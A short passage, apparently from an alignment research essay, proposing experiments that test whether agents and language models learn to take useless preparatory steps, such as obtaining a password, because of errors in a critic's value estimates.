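Hiding the rewards in some test levels would show how much the correction depends on seeing them. Making a few pickups irreversible would show how many serious mistakes the agents make before the correction takes effect.

For language models, a preparatory step such as obtaining a password could play the role of the key. Researchers would train copies of one model on tasks that require the step, half of them with a critic and half without. They would then test the copies and the original model on tasks where the step takes time and is clearly useless. The original model is needed for comparison because it may already have learned the habit from human text. If the copies trained without a critic take the useless step as often as those trained with one, and more often than the original model, errors in a critic's value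 estimates cannot be the main cause.
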